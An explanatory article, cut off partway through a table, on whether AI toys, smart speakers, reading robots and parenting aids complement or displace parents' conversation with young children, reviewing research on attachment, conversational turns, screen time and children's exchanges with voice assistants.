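# Designing AI childcare and parenting aids that complement rather than replace parental attention

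## What a parent's attention does for a young child, and which AI products could stand in for it

AI childcare and parenting aids are products that use artificial intelligence to talk with, teach, soothe or watch over a young child, or to advise the child's caregivers. They include stuffed animals that hold a conversation, smart speakers, robots that read picture books aloud, chatbots for parents, baby monitors, and cots that rock a crying infant. Machines can now do part of the work that used to need an adult in the room, so a designer has to ask whether the child ends up with more of a parent's attention or less. "Parent" here means any adult with a lasting caring role for the child, such as a grandparent or guardian. Most of the research concerns children from birth to about eight.

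### What passes between a parent and a young child

In attachment theory, which the psychiatrist John Bowlby developed, *attachment* means a child's use of particular adults as a source of safety. Suppose a two-year-old slips on the playground steps, runs past several friendly adults to her grandmother, sits in her lap for a minute and then goes back to the slide. Her grandmother served first as a "safe haven" and then as a "secure base" from which to explore. According to *Attachment to mothers and fathers during middle childhood*, each bond is separate, so a child may be attached to her father in a different way than to her mother. *Parent-Child Attachment*, an analysis of the concept, distinguishes attachment from ordinary sociability by whether the child seeks that person out when she is distressed. By this standard, a child who enjoys a talking bear hasn't shown attachment to it, but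 she may have if she goes to it when she is frightened.

Attachment depends a good deal on how the adult answers the child's signals. A *contingent response* is a prompt reply that fits what the child has just said or done. A baby says "ba", her father says "ba-ba!", and she tries again. Harvard Center on the Developing Child's *A Guide to Serve & Return* compares the exchange to a game of tennis. The exchange also includes nonverbal cues. Centre for Early Childhood's *Back and forth interactions* (2025) describes a baby who looks away because she has had enough, and an adult who notices and pauses. A device that takes in only speech would miss that cue.

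Eulau and Hirsh-Pasek (2024), in *From behavioral synchrony to language and beyond*, review the evidence on what makes a reply contingent, which they divide into content and timing. The content has to relate to what the child is attending to. In all 11 countries that one team examined, mothers mostly replied within two seconds of the end of the child's utterance. Recordings from nine-month-olds show the brain processing word meaning when a reply comes within that window, most strongly at 300 to 400 milliseconds. In experiments, infants adjusted their babbling to replies that fitted and came on time, but not to mistimed ones. However, the Centre for Early Childhood's briefing cites evidence that too much responsiveness can overstimulate a baby, and it treats missed cues as normal and repairable. A machine that answered every sound immediately would not be copying what attentive parents do.

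*Joint attention* means that two people attend to the same thing and each knows the other is doing so. For example, a child on a bus points at a digger and looks round at her mother, who looks at it too and says, "Yes, a digger!" The child hears the word while she is thinking about the digger. Eulau and Hirsh-Pasek describe an experiment in which toddlers of 14 to 23 months learned the names of new objects better when the adult followed the child's focus than when the adult redirected it. They also report a study in which researchers taught the caregivers of one-year-olds to notice what interested the child and talk about it. Among poorer families, the infants of trained caregivers were about four months ahead in vocabulary at 18 months. Because the researchers changed the adults' behaviour, this result is stronger evidence of cause than findings from the many studies that only observe families.

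### Counting conversation

Contingency and joint attention are hard to measure across a whole day at home, so researchers often count *conversational turns* instead. A turn is one exchange in which a child and an adult speak within five seconds of each other, whoever starts. For example, if a toddler says "More!" and her father asks, "More banana?", that counts as one turn.

*From data to discovery* describes LENA (Language Environment Analysis) as the usual instrument for recording young children's speech at home. The child wears a small recorder in a chest pocket for up to 16 hours in a day, and software counts the adult words spoken nearby, the child's own speech-like sounds and the conversational turns between the child and adults. The software excludes crying and television, and it does not register what anyone said.

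*Beyond the 30-Million-Word Gap* (Romeo, Leonard and colleagues, 2018) did more than any other study to shift attention from words to conversational turns. Its title refers to a 1995 estimate that children from better-off families had heard 30 million more words by the age of three than children from poorer ones. Romeo and colleagues asked the families of 36 children, aged from four and a half to nearly seven, to record a full weekend. For each of LENA's counts, they used the hour with the highest total. They also tested the children's vocabulary and grammar and combined the results into a verbal score.

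All three counts correlated with verbal scores, at 0.51 for turns, 0.36 for adult words and 0.34 for the child's own utterances. Once the researchers adjusted for parents' education and income, only turns still predicted the score. Every 11 additional turns in the peak hour corresponded to one more point on the verbal score, which had a standard deviation of 15 in this sample. The children then listened to short stories in a brain scanner, some played normally and some backwards. Those who had more turns at home showed a stronger response to the intelligible stories in Broca's area, a region of the left frontal lobe involved in producing and processing language. The number of adult words had no such relation to brain activity.

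The study was small and correlational. Another 27 children took part but did not provide complete data, and the researchers excluded children with low language scores. MIT News' *Back-and-forth exchanges boost children’s brain response to language* said that conversation "appears to change the child's brain", but Romeo and colleagues warn in the paper that "causation cannot be implied". The influence could also run the other way, because a child who speaks well is easier to talk with. Romeo and colleagues reply that the children's own utterances had the weakest link to the scores, which would be odd if talkative children were driving the result. This only partly answers the objection, since an able child may draw adults into conversation without talking more overall.

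Later evidence is consistent with this but not conclusive. In a 2021 study summarised by LENA, the organisation that makes the recorder, a group programme for families raised the number of conversational turns, and children with larger increases also had more brain growth and larger gains in language. *The Causal Effect of Parent–Child Interactions on Child Language Development* (Brushe, Mittinty and colleagues, 2025) used recordings that 296 Australian families made every six months, and statistical methods that make observational data imitate a randomised trial. It estimated the average language score at age four if every child had experienced a given level of conversation since infancy. On a scale where 100 is average and the standard deviation is 15, the estimate was 97.2 at the 5th percentile of turns, 102.2 at the median and 111.4 at the 95th. The method works only if the researchers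 measured all the other factors that matter, and they call the effects small.

At age four, the median child in the Australian sample had 704 conversational turns a day and the child at the 5th percentile had 126. A gap of about that size, sustained for years, is associated with a difference of about five points. On this evidence, one evening with a talking toy cannot matter much to a child's language, but a habit that removed hundreds of turns a day might.

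### The products

MIT News reported that Romeo's team hoped to study computer programs that could converse with children, and electronic reminders to parents to start a conversation. The market still divides fairly well into these two types. A *child-facing* aid talks to the child, and a *parent-facing* aid advises the adult, who then talks to the child. The table also shows when each aid is used and what a parent might otherwise be doing.

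| Product | Whom it talks to | Typical moment | What a parent might otherwise do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI toy | The child | Play, often with no adult beside the child | Join in, or leave the child to play alone |
| Smart speaker | Anyone in the room | Whenever someone asks it something | Answer the question, sing the song |
| Reading companion | The child, sometimes with a parent present | Story time | Read aloud |
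| Parenting chatbot | The parent | When a worry or a practical question comes up | Ask a relative or a nurse |
| Monitor | The parent, through alerts | Naps and nights | Listen out and look in |
| Automatic soother | Nobody: it rocks or plays sound | When a baby cries or stirs | Pick the baby up |

An AI toy here means a physical toy that uses a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, to hold open-ended conversation. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) covers Grem, Bondu and Miko 3, three toys that were popular at the time and whose makers describe them as companions that support learning. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, found that some toys were labelled 13+ although their advertising showed children of three to eight. A report in JMIR, a medical journal, mentions a reading companion called Luka, a penguin-shaped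 robot. Monitors and soothers don't converse with the child, but they belong in the table because they can change how often a parent goes to the cot. An alert may bring a parent sooner, and a rocking cot may settle the baby before anyone comes.

### What families have bought, and what they expect

*AI in the Toy Box* (Robb and Mann, 2026) has the best current figures on AI toys. This Common Sense Media survey of 1,004 American parents of children up to age eight ran from 1 to 8 December 2025 and did not count general voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri. Forty-nine percent of parents had bought an AI toy or device or were considering one, and 43% neither owned one nor intended to. Ownership alone was much lower, at 19% among parents of children aged five to eight and 12% among parents of younger children. The share who had bought one or were considering it was 78% among Black parents,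 61% among Hispanic parents and 36% among White parents.

Parents mostly want these toys to teach. In the same survey, Common Sense Media reports, 70% called helping the child learn extremely or very important. Far fewer wanted a companion. Robb and Mann found that 19% would at least somewhat like the toy to be one (the figure is 22% in the risk assessment), while 56% would not. Among parents whose children already used an AI toy every day, however, 48% had some interest in companionship, compared with 12% of non-users. Parents who like the idea may buy the toys, or living with a toy may make the idea more acceptable, and a single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

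Data collection was the most common concern, shared by 83% of parents, while 80% were concerned about hacking and 74% about the toy telling their child something inappropriate, untrue or unsafe. Common Sense Media (2026), announcing the results, added that 79% were concerned about setting limits on use. Sixty-three percent expected AI toys to affect time for traditional play such as blocks, dolls or drawing, and 28% expected a large reduction. Most of the parents who answered did not own an AI toy, so they were predicting this effect.

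Other products have spread further, though the surveys are hard to compare. Toys n Playthings' *New research finds parents put off by AI ads and content* reports that 87.4% of families in one 2026 survey owned a smart speaker or digital assistant. In Britain, the national standards body BSI (2026) found that half of children up to 16 had an AI-enabled toy or learning device. That is a much broader category, and a wider age range, than in the American survey. The Independent's *New survey reveals half of UK children own AI-enabled toy or device* (2026) reports from the same BSI research that 54% of parents would let a child play with an AI toy unsupervised.

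### Substitute or complement

For Common Sense Media's assessment of AI toys, the researchers themselves talked to the toys, through accounts set up with children's ages, and learned a good deal about how the toys respond. Finding out what a toy replaces would require knowing what the child would have done without it. This kind of testing therefore cannot confirm parents' fear that time with an AI toy replaces hands-on play, although the assessment states that it did.

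The same comparison defines substitutes and complements. Let *A*₁ be the parent-child interaction that a family has over some period with a product, and *A*₀ the interaction that the same family would have had over that period without it. The product is a *substitute* if *A*₁ is lower than *A*₀ in amount or quality, and a *complement* if its use keeps or raises both. *Displacement* is the loss of parent-child interaction caused by time spent with the device. The definitions include quality because a product could leave the number of conversational turns unchanged while reducing them to "press the button" and "put it down now".

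Nobody can observe *A*₀ directly, and much of the disagreement about these products comes from different guesses about it. Child and Family Development's *Your Child’s New Toy Talks Back. Here’s What the Research Says*, a clinic's article for parents, argues that every hour of pseudo-conversation with a toy takes an hour away from conversation with people. That is true only if a person would have been talking with the child during that hour. In the Common Sense Media survey, 23% of parents said they were likely to use an AI toy instead of screen time. If the child would otherwise have watched a tablet alone, the toy may not take away any conversation with a parent.

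A smart speaker might read a girl a 15-minute story at six o'clock while her father cooks. Without it, she would have watched cartoons in the next room, so the story doesn't reduce how much the two of them talk, and it adds to their conversation if she tells him about the dragon over dinner. If the speaker reads the same story at bedtime, on an evening when her father would otherwise have read it himself, they lose the exchanges they would have had when he stopped because she pointed at a picture or asked why the dragon was cross. The same product can therefore complement or replace a parent's attention, depending on what would have happened without it.

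In the kitchen case, the six o'clock story can also displace conversation if the daughter would otherwise have been standing on a stool beside her father, washing carrots and asking questions. And if the bedtime story gives him 15 minutes to finish the dishes, and he then sits on her bed and talks with her for longer than the reading would have taken, she may get more of his attention that evening than she would have without the device. The comparison therefore has to cover the whole day or week, not just the minutes when the device is on.

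## How a device reduces talk between parent and child

A device can reduce conversation at home by occupying the child, by occupying the parent, or by filling the room with sound. A girl watching cartoons on a tablet doesn't ask her father what he is cooking. If he is reading messages, he may not answer when she holds up a toy brick. If the television is on during lunch, they may talk less even if neither is watching. Among AI products, a talking toy can keep the child busy, a parenting chatbot can send the parent back to the phone, and a singing robot can add background noise.

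These causes often occur together, so they are hard to separate in data from real homes. *Correlates of mobile device use in young children*, a review of earlier studies, found that parents who use mobile devices more tend to have children who use them more. The distinction still matters to a designer, because making a toy quieter won't restore the talk a child misses while a parent is on the phone.

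### When a screen occupies the child

*Screen Time and Parent-Child Talk* (Brushe, Haag and colleagues, 2024) analysed recordings from 220 Australian families. Every six months between the ages of 12 and 36 months, each child wore a LENA recorder for 16 hours. The software flags electronic sound but does not distinguish screens from other sources, such as microwaves, so researchers listened to the flagged audio in five-minute segments and noted how long a screen was on. Average screen time rose from 88 minutes a day at 12 months to 172 minutes at 36 months.

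The researchers then adjusted for the child's sex and age, the mother's education, the main caregiver's psychological distress, the number of other children at home, and how often the family did things together, such as singing. At 36 months, each extra minute of screen time was associated with 6.6 fewer adult words, 4.9 fewer vocalisations by the child and 1.1 fewer conversational turns. At 18 months, each extra minute was associated with 0.3 fewer turns, and at 12 months screen time had no clear link with any of the three measures.

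"Screen time" in this study means any audible screen near the child while she was awake. The recordings do not show who was watching, so the total includes a tablet in the child's hands, a television in the background and a video on her mother's phone. It leaves out anything silent. Some of the estimated effect must come from distracted adults and from noise, although it is usually read as the effect of the child's own viewing.

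A more serious difficulty is that the link between more screen time and fewer conversational turns at 24, 30 and 36 months appears only after the adjustment. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a cohort study looking at screen use*, the psychologist Pete Etchells describes the more common pattern, in which links between screen use and poor outcomes weaken greatly or disappear once researchers account for other factors. A link that appears only after adjustment can be real, since families with more screen time may differ in some other way that increases talk and so hides the loss. But the finding then depends heavily on whether the researchers chose the right model.

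How the models handle age may matter most. Screen time and conversation both increased as the children grew, and the paper reports a single baseline for all five ages. If the unadjusted model made no other allowance for age, ordinary growth in talk would have masked any loss to screens among the older children. The adjusted model, which includes the child's age in months, could instead overstate the loss. Average turns rose quickly up to 24 months and then levelled off, at 709, 750 and 734 a day at the last three ages. If the model is based on steady growth, some of that levelling off could appear as an effect of screens.

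The estimate of 1.1 turns lost per minute of screen time also seems too high because it would mean that almost all conversation stops whenever a screen is on. Brushe and colleagues calculate a loss of 194 turns for the average 172 minutes of screen time at 36 months. Children actually had 734 turns, so without screens they would have had 928, or about 77 an hour if they were awake for 12 of the 16 recorded hours. An hour of screen time would have removed 68 of those 77. That could happen when a child watches alone, but it is hard to believe when a television is on while the family eats.

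Direct observation supports the idea that devices reduce talk, though it doesn't measure the loss over a whole day. *Dyadic Interactions, Communication and Regulation Skills* compared toddlers in Buenos Aires as they played with their caregivers, using either traditional toys or a mobile phone. With the toys, the toddlers spoke more and responded more often when the adult tried to share attention with them. The adults gave more help, in words and with their hands. The adults were present in both cases, so a screen can reduce talk even when the child isn't left alone with it.

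### What an hour a day could cost

Taken at face value, the estimate implies that an hour of screen time a day at 36 months reduces conversation by about 68 turns. A later study by Brushe and colleagues used the same cohort to estimate language scores at different levels of conversation, so turns can be converted into points. At 36 months, the estimated score rose from 100.42 at the 5th percentile of turns to 108.51 at the 95th. Most families are nearer the middle, so the gap between the 25th percentile and the median is a better guide to what an ordinary change in habits might do.

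At 36 months, a child at the 25th percentile had 432 turns a day and a child at the median had 689, a difference of 257. The corresponding language scores were 101.83 and 102.80, a difference of 0.97 points. The estimated cost of the hour is then:

68 ÷ 257 × 0.97 ≈ 0.26 points

That is less than 2% of the test's standard deviation of 15, too small for a parent or teacher to notice in one child. At the average screen time of 172 minutes, the same calculation gives about 0.7 points. The estimates for age four are steeper (259 turns and 2.18 points between the same percentiles), and on those figures losing 68 turns a day would mean a drop of nearly 0.6 points.

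This calculation assumes that screens cause the loss of turns and that the loss of turns causes the lower scores, but neither study was an experiment. The studies also share many families, so anything unusual about those families could affect both halves of the calculation.

It also assumes that the relationships are linear. Brushe and colleagues point out in the 2024 paper that talk might fall only after screen time passes some threshold, in which case the first half hour could have no effect on talk. The link between turns and language is not quite linear either. Between the 75th and 95th percentiles at 36 months, each turn corresponds to about twice as many points as in the middle, so a child in a very talkative household might lose more points from the same hour of screen time.

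Finally, the figure of a quarter of a point assumes that the loss lasts for years, because the language scores describe children who stayed at a given percentile at every recording from six months onwards. If anything, the figure is too high, because the estimated loss per minute was much smaller when the children were younger.

Lost conversation may still matter even if its effect on a language test is tiny. Brushe and colleagues studied children without language impairments, and they note that the test, which clinicians use to detect impairment, may miss subtle differences among these children. Parents also talk with their children for reasons unrelated to vocabulary. *Screen Use, Child Development and Family Involvement in Children Aged 2–7 Years*, a systematic review, describes a study that linked longer use of television and electronic devices to less closeness between parent and child,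 with correlations of −0.29 and −0.37. Those are larger than most figures in this field, although being less close may also lead parents and children to use screens more.

### When a device occupies the parent

Experiments give clearer evidence about parents' phones, because researchers can decide when the parent uses one. University of Delaware's *Do Cell Phones Distract Us From Interacting With Our Kids?* describes a study of 57 preschoolers in which some parents filled in a survey on a phone during playtime. Those parents and their children asked each other fewer questions than pairs without a survey. The children's questions matter as much as the parents', because a young child's question often starts a conversation.

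In another experiment, *Just a second, mommy's here*, mothers texted repeatedly while playing with their young children. They gave the play less useful structure than before the texting began, and the children made less effort to involve them. The mothers also tended to interfere less in the children's play, although this difference was not statistically significant. Less interference can leave a child room to explore, so a drop in parental involvement is not always harmful.

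*Mothers speak less to infants during detected real‐world phone use* (Mikhelson, Luong and colleagues, 2024) matched a week of phone logs with LENA recordings from 16 mothers at home. Their babies, about four months old on average, heard 16% less speech while the phone was in use, and 26% less when the mother used it for only a minute or two. Baby monitors and parenting apps that send frequent alerts may therefore interrupt more talk than the total time spent checking them suggests. The cause is less certain than in the experiments, since a mother may well pick up her phone because the baby has gone quiet.

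A momentary drop in talk also doesn't necessarily reduce the day's total. In one set of four-hour recordings, mothers' phone use was associated with less speech to children aged 12 to 15 months over five-minute periods, but not over the whole four hours. Perhaps the mothers made up for the interruptions afterwards, or those who used their phones more were more talkative in general.

The broadest summary of long-term effects is a 2025 meta-analysis by Toledo-Vargas and colleagues. They combined 21 studies from 10 countries, with almost 15,000 children under five, according to the University of Wollongong's *Research finds parents’ screen time may hinder child development*. They looked at parents' use of a device in the child's presence while the child was not engaged with it. In a summary for clinicians, Harp reports that this use had a correlation of −0.14 with the child's cognition, −0.10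 with attachment, 0.15 with behaviour such as aggression, and 0.23 with the child's own screen time. The −0.14 correlation means parents' device use accounts for about 2% of the variation in cognitive scores. Harp adds that the studies generally do not quantify how much use it takes to have an effect.

The strongest correlation was between the parent's device use and the child's. A chatbot that keeps a father on his phone for another 20 minutes each evening may also affect how soon his daughter gets a tablet, although correlations alone cannot establish that.

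More recent evidence suggests that the parent's phone could matter more for a child's language development than the child's own screen time. Yang, Furnes and colleagues (2026), in *Screen Use and Children's Language Development From Ages 5 to 7 Years*, tested 747 Norwegian children once a year for three years. For each extra hour a day that the primary parent spent on a smartphone, the child's score for understanding words grew by 0.42 fewer points a year. The child's own screen time was not significantly related to growth in vocabulary or grammar.

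Differences in measurement could explain at least part of this contrast. Contemporary Pediatrics' *Parent smartphone use linked to slower vocabulary growth in young children* (2026) reports that parents took their own phone time from the phone's usage data but estimated their children's screen time. Rough estimates tend to hide real relationships. The researchers also tested several measures of screen use, and most showed no link with language growth, so a single positive result deserves some caution. They measured screen use only at the start and could not separate work on the phone from leisure. Even so, a company that counts only the minutes a child spends with its product could miss an effect on the parent.

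### When sound fills the room

The longest record of how noise affects family talk comes from television. *Audible television and decreased adult words, infant vocalizations, and conversational turns* (2009) studied 329 children aged 2 to 48 months, who wore a recorder on random days for up to two years. Each hour of audible television was associated with about 770 fewer adult words, fewer conversational turns and fewer sounds from the child. The researchers, quoted in Live Science's *TV Causes Learning Lag in Infants*, thought that some of the reduction came from children being left alone in front of the set and some from adults who were present but distracted.

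Observing parents and children in the same room removes part of that uncertainty. ABC News' *Less TV Brings More Parent-Child Interaction* reports that parents spent about 20% less time talking to their children while a television was on, and that they were less attentive and responsive. This reduction is far smaller than the Australian estimate would require, since that estimate implies that parents are nearly silent. *Effects of screen exposure on young children's cognitive development*, a review, concludes that background television reduces the amount and quality of children's interaction with parents and also distracts children from their own activity.

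Electronic toys that make noise have a similar effect. In one experiment, 26 parents played at home with their infants, aged 10 to 16 months, in 15-minute sessions with electronic toys, traditional toys and books. Parents spoke about 40 words a minute with the electronic toys, 56 with the traditional toys and 67 with the books. The difference was proportionally greater for words related to the content of the toy or book, such as the name of an animal or a shape. Parents used about two of these a minute with the electronic toys, four with the traditional toys and seven with the books. With the electronic toys, parents and babies also took the fewest conversational turns, and parents replied to their babies least often. In a later thesis, Statham similarly found that parents talked most with picture books, less with traditional toys and least with electronic ones.

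*Electronic Toys Decrease the Quantity and Lexical Diversity of Spoken Language* extended the comparison to children's own speech, studying children with autism and others of the same age. Both groups talked less and used fewer different words with electronic toys. The researchers observed that the toys' speech, songs and animal noises "often left little room for children to contribute" and sometimes interrupted a child mid-utterance.

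When a baby presses the cow on a plastic farm, the toy makes the moo her mother might have made, then plays a song. Her mother could still say "Yes, a cow! Like the one we saw on Sunday," but she has to wait for the song to finish, and by then the baby may have pressed the pig. The toy's lights and buttons also occupy the child, so these experiments do not isolate the effect of sound. They do show that parents can talk less even while they are sitting on the floor and trying to play.

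### What the parent would otherwise have been doing

In *The effects of maternal smartphone use on mother–child interaction*, Lederer, Artzi and Borodkin (2022) compared using a smartphone with reading a printed magazine, a comparison that most research on phones lacks. They observed 33 Israeli mothers with their two- to three-year-olds while the mother used a phone, while she read a magazine, and while the two played without interruption. Mothers spoke less, missed more of their children's bids for attention and exchanged fewer conversational turns when they had either the phone or the magazine than during uninterrupted play.

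A toddler may lose little when his mother picks up a phone if she would otherwise have been reading a magazine, but he could lose a good deal if she would have been playing with him. Free play is a natural baseline for an experiment, but it is a demanding standard for a parent with laundry to fold and a baby to feed. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at screen time and parent-child talk* (2024), the developmental psychologist Marina Bazhydai suggests that researchers compare interruptions from technology with other kinds. A phone may still do more harm over a week than a magazine, because it is always within reach and sends alerts.

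Conversational turns give a way to put numbers on the earlier comparison between *A*₀ and *A*₁. Let *t* be the hours a device is in use, *r*₀ the turns per hour that parent and child would have had during that time without it, and *r*₁ the turns per hour they have while it is on. Let *g* be any extra turns that it leads to later. The number of turns lost, *A*₀ − *A*₁, is:

*t* × (*r*₀ − *r*₁) − *g*

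Suppose a child listens to a story robot for half an hour and exchanges 10 conversational turns an hour with her mother while it is on. If her mother would otherwise have played with her, at 80 turns an hour, they lose 35 turns. If her mother would have been on a work call in the same room, at 14 turns an hour, they lose two, and a short chat about the story afterwards more than makes up for it.

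Research on screens usually provides some estimate of *r*₁ but only a rough one of *r*₀. Statistical adjustment compares a family with similar families, which may have had quite different reasons for turning a screen on. The review of children's mobile device use also found a link between that use and parents' stress. An exhausted parent might give a child a tablet because conversation has already broken down. Without the tablet they might have talked more, or they might have argued, which a recorder would also count as conversational turns.

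In the experiment with noisy toys, parents and infants playing with the electronic toys exchanged 1.64 turns a minute, or about 98 an hour. The 12-month-olds in the Australian recordings averaged 369 turns over 16 hours, or about 23 an hour. The studies may have counted turns differently, the Australian figure includes naps, and parents probably try harder when they know a researcher is recording a play session. But the gap is so wide that a baby with a noisy toy and an attentive parent probably gets more conversation than she does in an ordinary hour. The choice between a talking toy and a wooden one may matter less than whether the toy encourages the parent to join in or lets the parent leave the child to play alone.

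### Whether a talking device would displace more than a screen

It is guesswork to apply any of these numbers to conversational AI, which differs from a television or a singing toy farm in ways that could make the effect on talk larger or smaller.

The strongest reason to expect a conversational device to displace more talk between parent and child than a video does is that it answers questions. A three-year-old watching a cartoon about worms still has to find an adult if she wants to know why worms come out in the rain. If a smart speaker tells her, her father never hears the question. Over a year he might miss hundreds of chances to talk with her, including those where he would have said "I don't know, let's go and look." A conversational device can also hold a child's interest longer than a recording can, especially if it ends each answer with another question. Parents may also feel more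 comfortable leaving the room when something seems to be keeping the child company.

A device could also get in the way of talk when the parent stays with the child. *Policymakers and Researchers Zero In On the Impact of AI Toys* (Spichak, 2026) describes a University of Cambridge study that observed 14 children and their parents with an AI toy called Gabbo. The toy could not always tell whether the parent or the child was speaking, which made it difficult for the three to play together. If the toy replies when a father speaks to his daughter, he may find it easier to keep quiet.

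On the other hand, a device without a screen leaves the child's eyes and hands free. She can build a tower while she listens, look up at her mother and show her a brick. Her mother can hear both sides of her conversation with the device from across the kitchen and join in, which she can't easily do with a silent game on a tablet. A device that responds only when spoken to should also leave more quiet than a television left on all afternoon. A parent who asks a speaker to set a timer may avoid picking up a phone and seeing notifications.

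The balance of these differences probably depends on the child's age as well as the device's design. A baby cannot ask a speaker questions, so it mainly makes sound and may distract her parents. A four-year-old who asks questions all day has much more talk that could go to the device instead of a parent. Even an excellent answer that teaches her something could displace a conversation with her father.

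Nobody appears to have measured how much parent-child talk an AI toy or voice assistant displaces at home. Spichak reports that an estimated 22 million AI toys were sold worldwide in 2025, yet the Cambridge researchers could find only seven studies of such toys and early development. All seven dated from 2019 to 2022, before products with large language models became common.

Research in this area is still at an early stage. *ELLA* (2026), a more recent home trial, placed a storytelling robot with ten children for eight days each. Parents chose four words for the child to learn and kept a diary of what they observed, and the researchers checked every story beforehand. Parents can record in a diary that the family gathered round the robot after dinner, but not how much they would have talked without it. Eight days is also a short trial, and parents who sit and listen during the first week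 may be doing chores instead by the second month.

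## What children get from talking with a machine compared with a person

When a child spends half an hour talking with a device instead of a parent, how much that matters depends partly on how the two conversations compare. Most of the evidence comes from homes with a voice assistant, such as Alexa or Google Assistant, and from experiments in which either a machine or a person reads a child a story.

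### Voice assistants at home

In the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Different but complementary*, the education researcher Ying Xu writes that children ask an assistant questions such as what six plus six equals, how far away black holes are, and how to make an invisible potion. They also make small talk, telling the assistant their favourite colour or princess and asking about its own.

Children use smart speakers more for entertainment than for asking questions, however. Wald, Piotrowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Google family home*, surveyed 370 Dutch parents who had a child aged three to eight and had owned a Google Assistant speaker for at least six months. Parents rated how often the child used it alone, on a six-step scale from practically never to several times a day. Entertainment, such as music and stories, averaged highest (3.34), followed by assistance with things like timers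 and lights (3.21), information (2.84) and communication (2.37). Speakers may therefore displace less talk with parents than feared, because children don't ask them questions that often.

For each of these purposes, parent and child used the speaker together slightly more often than the child used it alone. Thirty-one percent of families used it little for any purpose, and only 8% used it heavily for all of them. Parents may not know about every request their child makes, though. The survey also dates from May and June 2024, before many families had an assistant based on a language model. ConnectSafely's *Amazon Upgrades Alexa with AI, and a New Echo for Kids* describes a children's speaker that can make up a story about a blue rabbit and a boy named Noah. Children may make more requests if an assistant can respond to almost any of them.

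Some children encounter digital voice assistants before they can talk. In *Are they really Digital Voice Assistants?*, Gillen (2025) reports that two-thirds of the British families surveyed, all with children up to age three, had one at home.

Children do not always understand what they are talking to. In *Designing Smarter Conversational Agents for Kids* (2025), one child thought that a person listened to the questions, looked up the answers and read them out. Another felt as if they were chatting with a friend on the phone. Children expected the assistant to remember earlier conversations and to ask them what they meant when they were unclear. They also sometimes mistook a short spoken summary for the complete answer, which would give them little reason to ask a follow-up question.

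### When the assistant mishears

In a well-known early study of smart speakers in homes, Erin Beneteau, a speech-language pathologist, and her colleagues gave an Amazon Echo Dot to each of ten families who had never owned a smart speaker and followed them for four weeks. In the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Alexa, Let's Work on Your Communication Skills*, Beneteau reports that all ten families had trouble getting Alexa to understand them. When one child said, "Alexa, count in Spanish," Alexa translated the word "count" instead. A four-year-old asked for jokes throughout the study but could not explain why they were funny, because the jokes relied on double meanings.

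Beneteau found that an unhelpful reply such as "hmmm…I'm not sure" made these problems harder to fix than a wrong answer did. If a girl asks for a song about a bear and hears one about a pear, she knows which word to say more clearly. If the assistant says only that it isn't sure, she has to guess whether she spoke too quietly, chose the wrong word or asked for something it can't do.

An accident showed what children do when a device can't hear them. Cheng, Yen and colleagues, in *Why Doesn’t It Work?* (2018), gave 14 children aged three to five a tablet game to play at home for two weeks. One part required the child to say "quack" to a cartoon duck, but the researchers' recording software had taken over the microphone, so the duck never responded. In 107 recordings of this part of the game, the children repeated themselves 79% of the time, varied their volume 63% of the time and changed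 the word or its pronunciation 34% of the time. They often paused for as long as ten seconds, as though it were the duck's turn to speak. They ignored only two of the game's 91 prompts to quack.

The children asked a parent for help in just six recordings, although parents were nearby or taking part in more than half. Parents usually stepped in without being asked. They told the child to try again, then quacked at the tablet themselves, then admitted they didn't know what was wrong. Some eventually said the game was broken, and the children accepted this.

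People misunderstand young children too. Cheng and colleagues cite a study in which toddlers' first attempts to tell their mothers something failed about two-thirds of the time. But a parent can show the child which part was unclear. When a mother asks, "You want what to eat?", her child learns that she heard everything except the name of the food.

A failed request can bring a parent into the conversation. A father who hears his daughter shouting at a speaker may come over and help her work out what to say. *Parenting with Alexa* (Beneteau, Boone and colleagues, 2020), which covers the same ten families, argues that a speaker in a shared room gives the whole family access to technology, which also makes it easy for a parent to join in. Better speech recognition will make the device less frustrating, but it will also give parents less reason to help, so the child's use of it could become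 more solitary.

Mavrina, Szczuka and colleagues (2022) studied nine families who were new to Alexa. They report in *Alexa, you're really stupid* that, over time, both children and adults became less likely to repeat themselves when Alexa misunderstood them. The strategies family members chose for handling misunderstandings did not depend significantly on age.

Newer technology still has this problem. *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (2026) describes misheard words, failed requests and incomplete answers as common when children use voice assistants. In the eight-day home trial of the storytelling robot *ELLA*, eight of nine children said they liked or loved it. The other child, Andrew, complained that "she doesn't want to talk to me" after the robot failed to recognise his request for another story. He took the failure as a rejection, while an adult would probably have blamed the microphone.

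### How a reading agent asks and answers

*Dialogic reading* means reading aloud while asking the child questions and building on her answers. It suits experiments because researchers can give a machine and a person the same book and the same questions, then test what the child understood.

In *Same benefits, different communication patterns*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021) describe a conversational agent they built on a Google Home Mini, a small smart speaker. It plays a recording of a woman reading *Three Bears in a Boat*, in which three young bears break their mother's seashell and set out to find another, while the child follows along in a printed copy. The agent stops nine times to ask a question. Six of the questions have answers in the text, such as "What did the bears break?" The other three are harder and ask the child to infer or summarise something, such as how the bears searched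 for the seashell.

Software converts the child's answer into text and sorts it into one of four categories:

- a correct answer
- an incorrect answer
- a statement that she doesn't know
- anything else, including silence or a remark about another subject.

The agent then picks a scripted reply for that category, which usually tells the child whether she was right and explains the answer. In her essay for the Joan Ganz Cooney Center, Xu says the speaker in her studies also gives small hints to children who need help. For the question about what the bears broke, a hint might be "It was blue, and it belonged to their mother."

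Xu and colleagues tested the agent on 20 children in three rounds to prepare it for what children might say. When the agent asked what was going to happen with the weather, the researchers had expected answers such as "stormy" or "rainy". Many children said that it was scary, so the team added that to the recognised answers. By the end, the software's decisions agreed closely with a human coder's, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

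This method works well as long as the child keeps to the story. If she says, "My grandpa has a boat," the software treats her remark the same as silence. Her father could ask whether she remembers going fishing in it. An agent that uses a language model can reply to a remark its designers never expected, but it has no memory of the fishing trip to draw on.

### Similar comprehension

Xu, Aubele and Vigil (2022), in *Dialogue with a conversational agent promotes children’s story comprehension via enhancing engagement*, tested the agent with 117 children aged three to six. They randomly assigned each child to hear the story from the speaker or from an adult experimenter, with or without the questions. The experimenter used the same script as the agent, including the replies. The session lasted about 15 minutes, and afterwards the children took a comprehension test scored out of 23. The researchers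 also divided the video of each session into five-second segments and noted whether the child spoke in each one.

| Reader | Children | Average comprehension score | Segments with talk about the story | Segments with other talk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent, with questions | 33 | 11.6 | 13% | 1% |
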